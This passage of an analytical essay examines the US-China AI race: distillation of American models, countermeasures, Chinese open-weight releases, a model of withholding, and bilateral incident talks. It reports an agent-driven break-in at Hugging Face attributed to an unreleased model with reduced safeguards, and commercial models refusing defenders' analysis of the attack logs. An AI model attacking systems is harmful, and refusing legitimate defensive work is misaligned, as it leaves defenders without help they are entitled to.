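The amount of text a developer copies is a poor guide to its value. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so the billions that the agencies describe would be a small fraction of the total. But a few thousand good examples late in training can improve a particular skill. The Shanghai team used its 5,000 answers from o1 this way, and by that standard even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a lot.

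A better test would compare how quickly Chinese models have caught up in different skills. According to Anthropic, the campaigns concentrated on programming, using software tools and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. If Chinese models had caught up much faster in these skills than in others, this would support the official American view. It wouldn't be conclusive, because customers pay for these skills and developers would work on them anyway. The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without the copied data. Only the Chinese developers could easily do this, and they have little reason to publish the result.

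The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate. Copying probably shortens the gap by weeks or months in the skills that developers target. It can't explain the advances in efficiency, and it doesn't remove the need for chips.

Bessent claims that China can "never get ahead" because it distils American models. That would be true of a country that only copied, but a laggard could spend the money it saved by copying on original research, and then overtake the leader. East Germany's own innovation, however, declined as it stole more, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

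Copying may also affect safety. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible, since a developer collecting examples of the original's programming doesn't need to collect its refusals. But Anthropic doesn't report testing this, and a Chinese developer could add its own safeguards.

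### What the countermeasures do

American companies have tightened access to their models, and Anthropic has strengthened identity checks for the types of account copiers abused most often. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but a determined company can replace the accounts it loses.

Blocking copiers also leaves both sides knowing less about each other. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could see which skills MiniMax wanted and how quickly it changed plans. Anthropic learned this from its own customer records, without spying. If MiniMax stopped using Claude, Anthropic would lose that information. Chinese engineers would also find it harder to test American models themselves, and might have to rely more on published scores and rumours.

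American companies can learn more about copying by sharing information with each other, because a company that divides its requests among several American services may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and the April memorandum commits the government to sharing what it knows as well. This should make copying campaigns easier to find, and it slows the laggard if the companies act on what they learn. But when the government publishes its findings, as it did in September, Chinese companies learn which of their activities it has noticed and can change their methods.

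The agencies also recommend giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers that are less useful for training. If the copier doesn't notice, this could slow it more than closing its account would, because the copier would waste time and chips on bad data. But honest customers may receive the altered answers too. If 100 accounts out of 100,000 belong to copiers, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it would flag 90 copiers and 999 honest customers.

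Altered answers could also mislead a rival about how capable the model is. A Chinese team that was only testing the model might conclude that American AI was weaker than it is, which might make the Chinese government less anxious to catch up. But if the team discovered the deception, it would have less reason to trust any later American disclosure.

Developers can also hide more of their models' reasoning. OpenAI has withheld the full reasoning of its models since it released o1 in 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. This protects know-how, because worked solutions are particularly useful for training. Rivals can still largely judge how capable a model is from its answers. However, outside researchers lose a way to check whether a model is behaving deceptively or dangerously.

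Chip controls differ because they also slow a laggard that doesn't copy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The controls are likely to leave Washington with less information later, because a company that rents American chips abroad depends on suppliers that Washington can question, while one that uses Chinese chips at home is harder to observe.

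The United States has so far mostly threatened sanctions over distillation rather than imposed them. In April a House committee advanced a bill that would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and list the companies responsible, and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security explains in *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The threat may already have had some effect, since Chinese developers have asked their regulator what is allowed. Sanctions would most hurt companies that still depend on American chips, software or customers, but each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to reduce that dependence.

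## Publication, demonstrations and official talks in the US-China race

Chinese developers copy American models, but they also publish the weights of their own. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The licence let anyone use and modify R1, and DeepSeek added six smaller models for people with less computing power. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. K3 is so large that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, which most people who can download the weights don't have.

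### Why Chinese companies publish their best models

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection against competitors, while openness earns respect and attracts talented people. Developers in general also have commercial motives for openness. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), publishing a model can win users, make a competitor's product less valuable and establish a technical standard.

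Chinese companies probably have two more reasons to release open models. Foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China can run an open model on their own computers. And a company that can't get enough advanced chips to serve everyone can let users run the model on their own chips.

The Chinese government approves of these releases. Its 2025 action plan on global AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities, and Commey presents R1 and K3 as industrial examples of this policy. The plan came out in July 2025, six months after R1, so it can't have caused that release. The government had supported open-source software for years, but companies seem to have had enough reasons of their own to publish.

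Developers have adopted Chinese models quickly. In September 2025 American models handled 76 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A year later Chinese models handled about three times as much as American ones, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article by the commentator Wang Zhiyuan. That ratio probably overstates China's share of the whole market, because many customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

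### What the releases reveal about China's position

Anyone can test a published model without the developer watching. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Commey warns that part of the newer evidence comes from only a few simulated computer networks.

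Public rankings are easy to misread. Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives the best American model 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, in a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. Huxiu reports this as a gap of 2.7 percent, and China Daily's figure of around 3 percent probably refers to the same gap. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the gap to 1.6 percent without changing the models. A difference of 39 points means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The ranking doesn't show how the two models compare on tasks that most people can't judge, such as AI research.

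### How Americans reacted to R1

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips than they had thought. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". A few days later he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He also credited R1 for OpenAI's decision to show users more of its models' reasoning.

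Altman's statements are better evidence of cause than the order of events, because he named R1 as the reason. But he was talking about what OpenAI would release and when, which doesn't show that its research sped up. Some of the releases that followed were not responses to R1. OpenAI's o3-mini came out on 31 January, but Altman had promised it before R1 appeared. Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres, became public the day after R1's release, too soon for a project of that size to have been a reaction.

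In July 2025 the US government published an AI Action Plan that supported open-weight models and called for stronger enforcement of chip controls. In August OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss. R1 plausibly prompted OpenAI's decision, given what Altman had said. Its influence on the government's plan is harder to judge, because Meta was already arguing for open models before R1.

Overall, R1 probably made American companies somewhat more open and quicker to release what they had. This could also help China. Commey notes that American support for open models may strengthen defences at home but give rivals access to comparable systems sooner.

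### Whom withholding delays

Commey models what a developer achieves by withholding an AI model that could be used for both attack and defence, for instance in cybersecurity. The two main groups considered are sophisticated adversaries, which might include a foreign intelligence agency, and defenders, including the many people and organisations who maintain software. Members of either group may get an equivalent model another way, such as by building one, stealing one or using a foreign release.

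The time this takes is random. If a group obtains equivalents at a rate λ, the chance that it has one by time *t* is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

In the main example, the rate is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43. The formula gives the following chances if the developer withholds its model.

| Time | Adversary has an equivalent | Defender has an equivalent |
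|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 30% |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% |

Publishing the model would raise all these chances to 100 percent. After a year, the adversary would have gained 39 percentage points and the defender 50. Withholding it therefore favours whichever group can find a substitute sooner.

The developer may still have reason not to publish, because publication also helps less skilled attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, and the developer can't take the weights back. The paper compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions and counts how often each policy is best for society.

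| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 44% |
| Give selected defenders a head start, then publish | 31% |
| Offer the model only as a controlled service | 18% |
| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 7% |

These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions, and they are not probabilities. With a wider range, controlled access is best in 32 percent of cases. It does particularly well when there are many unskilled attackers and sophisticated ones are slow to find substitutes.

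In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. OpenAI traced the attack mainly to an unreleased research model it was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran themselves. A defender therefore benefited from a rival country's publication, though one case can't show how often this happens.

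Commey's results don't transfer directly to a race, because the model starts after the developer has finished its work. It measures an adversary's gains only as harm from attacks and leaves out the effect on who builds the next AI model. If Arden publishes an AI model that Brell would have needed 1.05 years to match, Brell can use that time to build something better. Brell saves no time if it already has an equivalent, though its engineers may still learn something from Arden's version. So the case for publication is weaker for a leader that wants to protect a large lead than for the society in Commey's model.

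### Announcing models that rivals can't try

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September. Both companies restricted access and published results on what the models could do in cybersecurity.

Restricted access resembles the head start that defenders get in Commey's model. The head start is worth little if defenders are slow to use it. A selected defender takes about five months on average to put protection in place, and with a one-year head start, it has a 70 percent chance of finishing before an adversary gets an equivalent model. By the same formula, the chance would be 55 percent if the adversary needed only six months on average, and 11 percent if the defender took two years and the adversary three months.

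These launches are weak displays of strength because Beijing can't easily check the published results. Restricting access loses a company sales, but this does little to make its claim more credible, because a company with a disappointing model would lose few sales by calling it too dangerous to release. Restricted access is better evidence of caution than of capability, though it does make distillation harder.

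The Hugging Face break-in was probably a more convincing demonstration than either launch, although OpenAI didn't intend it as one. Hugging Face confirmed the attack, and OpenAI had no reason to stage something so embarrassing. The break-in also showed that OpenAI had an unreleased model that could carry out such an attack.

American officials present the companies' lead as a national achievement, though a company's launch isn't necessarily a message from Washington. Trump said in November that the United States was leading in AI "by a lot" and that he had spoken to Xi Jinping about it (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). This is cheap talk, since Xi would expect an American president to say it whether or not the lead was large.

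Trump also said that whoever wins the AI race "wins". A rival that believed him would think second place was worth very little, and in the race models that belief is a reason to take less care.

There is little evidence of how the launches changed Chinese views. Huxiu's article appeared in late September, after OpenAI had announced Astra, and argued that it was no longer very useful to talk of an American lead. It relied on public rankings and usage figures, which are poor guides to models that few people can use. It also gives one commentator's opinion, not that of the Chinese government, which discussed shared risks in its statements about the autumn talks but not how far ahead it thinks the United States is.

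States' own military displays reveal even less about the race for advanced AI. China showed drones and uncrewed submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Foreign observers could photograph the machines but couldn't tell how well they would work without a human operator. In September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The announcement signals an intention to invest, but it costs much less than equipping the command.

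### What allies share and keep back

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests AI models. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Both belong to an international network of such institutes, which held its first meeting in November 2024. Members promised to share research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate".

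Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that an institute decide what is appropriate to share by asking first whether the information might belong to a company, and then whether a leak could improve rivals' capabilities or endanger national security.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
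| Decide case by case | Detailed testing methods, forecasts of capabilities, test results after a model's release |
| Don't share with the whole network | Test results and access before release, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

The two institutes' joint tests fall into the last category, but Thurnherr allows for sharing such material with a trusted ally. The main worry is that sharing with more people makes leaks more likely. Companies might then stop cooperating with the institutes, which depend on them for access. Even a test result can help a rival, because it may point to a line of research the rival hadn't thought promising.

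Thurnherr's framework is a proposal and doesn't describe what the institutes actually exchange. But it is useful for judging the talks between Washington and Beijing, because an incident channel may need to carry information that Thurnherr would keep even from most allies.

### An incident channel between rivals

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that meeting led to no regular exchange. In September 2026 they held what China's commerce ministry described as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

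One possible reason for the channel was a mistake by the US military. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that in spring 2026 an AI chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst realised the intelligence was false. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before Bessent and He met. Huxiu links the two events, but neither government has, and officials had probably planned such a high-level meeting well before the story appeared.

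*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of the September agreement, which use nearly the same words. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would happen by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would be in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text didn't use the term.

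Neither text defined an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He points out that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents to it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both spoke to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, for *US, China plan AI incident channel*. According to Huxiu, the governments also hadn't settled who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report, and China didn't want the United States to set the threshold alone.

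A warning is useful only if the recipient believes it. Suppose an AI agent from Arden shuts down a hospital in Brell. Brell estimates a 30 percent chance that the attack was deliberate, and will retaliate if its estimate is above 25 percent. Arden calls to say it was an accident.

- If Arden would make the same call after a deliberate attack, Brell learns nothing and retaliates.
- If Arden would make the call after only half of deliberate attacks, Brell lowers its estimate to 18 percent and holds back.

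Arden could make its call more convincing by sharing records of what the agent did, but those records might reveal how the agent works or which weaknesses it found. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. By Thurnherr's standards, the governments could start by agreeing on how to define an incident, which would reveal almost nothing.

### What happened in Shenzhen

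On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In Thurnherr's terms, general testing standards would be easy to share, but detailed methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities would not.

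Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The state-run Global Times, relaying the official news agency Xinhua, gave a more general account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

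The two accounts are compatible, but Xi's words commit China to less. A government could say that AI was under human control because people had set its objectives, even if no one approved individual attacks. The United States might interpret Bessent's phrase, "major military actions", just as flexibly. The agreement is also unwritten, so neither side has a text to check the other's conduct against.

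The leaders' meeting was separate from the promised exchange between officials. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next AI dialogue was due on 27 November. It isn't yet clear whether that session took place or what it covered.

### Openness and the American lead

Trump has said he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China, and people who agree with him can point to cases where other countries have benefited from American technology. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, for military use. The model was small and fairly old, so they probably gained little. A leading model could be worth much more, and its developer couldn't recall it once it was released.

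This is a strong argument against publishing the best American models, but a weaker one against sharing incident warnings or common testing standards, which contain little that a rival could use to build a model. Critics may reply that talks tend to expand, and that testers who compare methods in detail will eventually give away know-how. The best safeguard would be to agree in advance on what the talks exclude. American negotiators have already kept chip controls off the agenda, according to Huxiu.

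The size of the lead affects how willing each side is to talk. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks, though he considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees the same lead as an obstacle because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both could be right, since a country that feels secure in its lead may be happy to discuss safety while the country behind refuses any limit that would keep it there.

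Proposals to slow down depend even more on knowing the gap. Amodei's rule, that democracies should slow by no more than their lead over China, requires an estimate of that lead that includes unreleased models. If the United States believed it was nine months ahead and slowed by six, but its true lead was four, China would end up two months ahead. Neither incident warnings nor an exchange of testing practices would reveal the true lead, so the current talks do little to make Amodei's proposal workable. An unconditional pause would need no estimate, but it would do nothing to stop China from catching up. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to impose such a pause in November.

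### Whether the talks changed the pace

The talks have not visibly slowed either country, but neither government has said the talks should do so. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls. China objected and threatened countermeasures, yet both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

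Trump told reporters that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Such rules could eventually slow development, but he ruled out any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

If a slowdown follows the talks, or American spending rises after a Chinese release, the timing alone isn't enough to establish the cause. Either country could also change speed because of accidents, chip shortages or pressure from investors. The most useful evidence that one side reacted to what the other revealed would be a decision-maker's explanation from the time, like Altman's remarks about R1, or a plan that changed soon after the news arrived.
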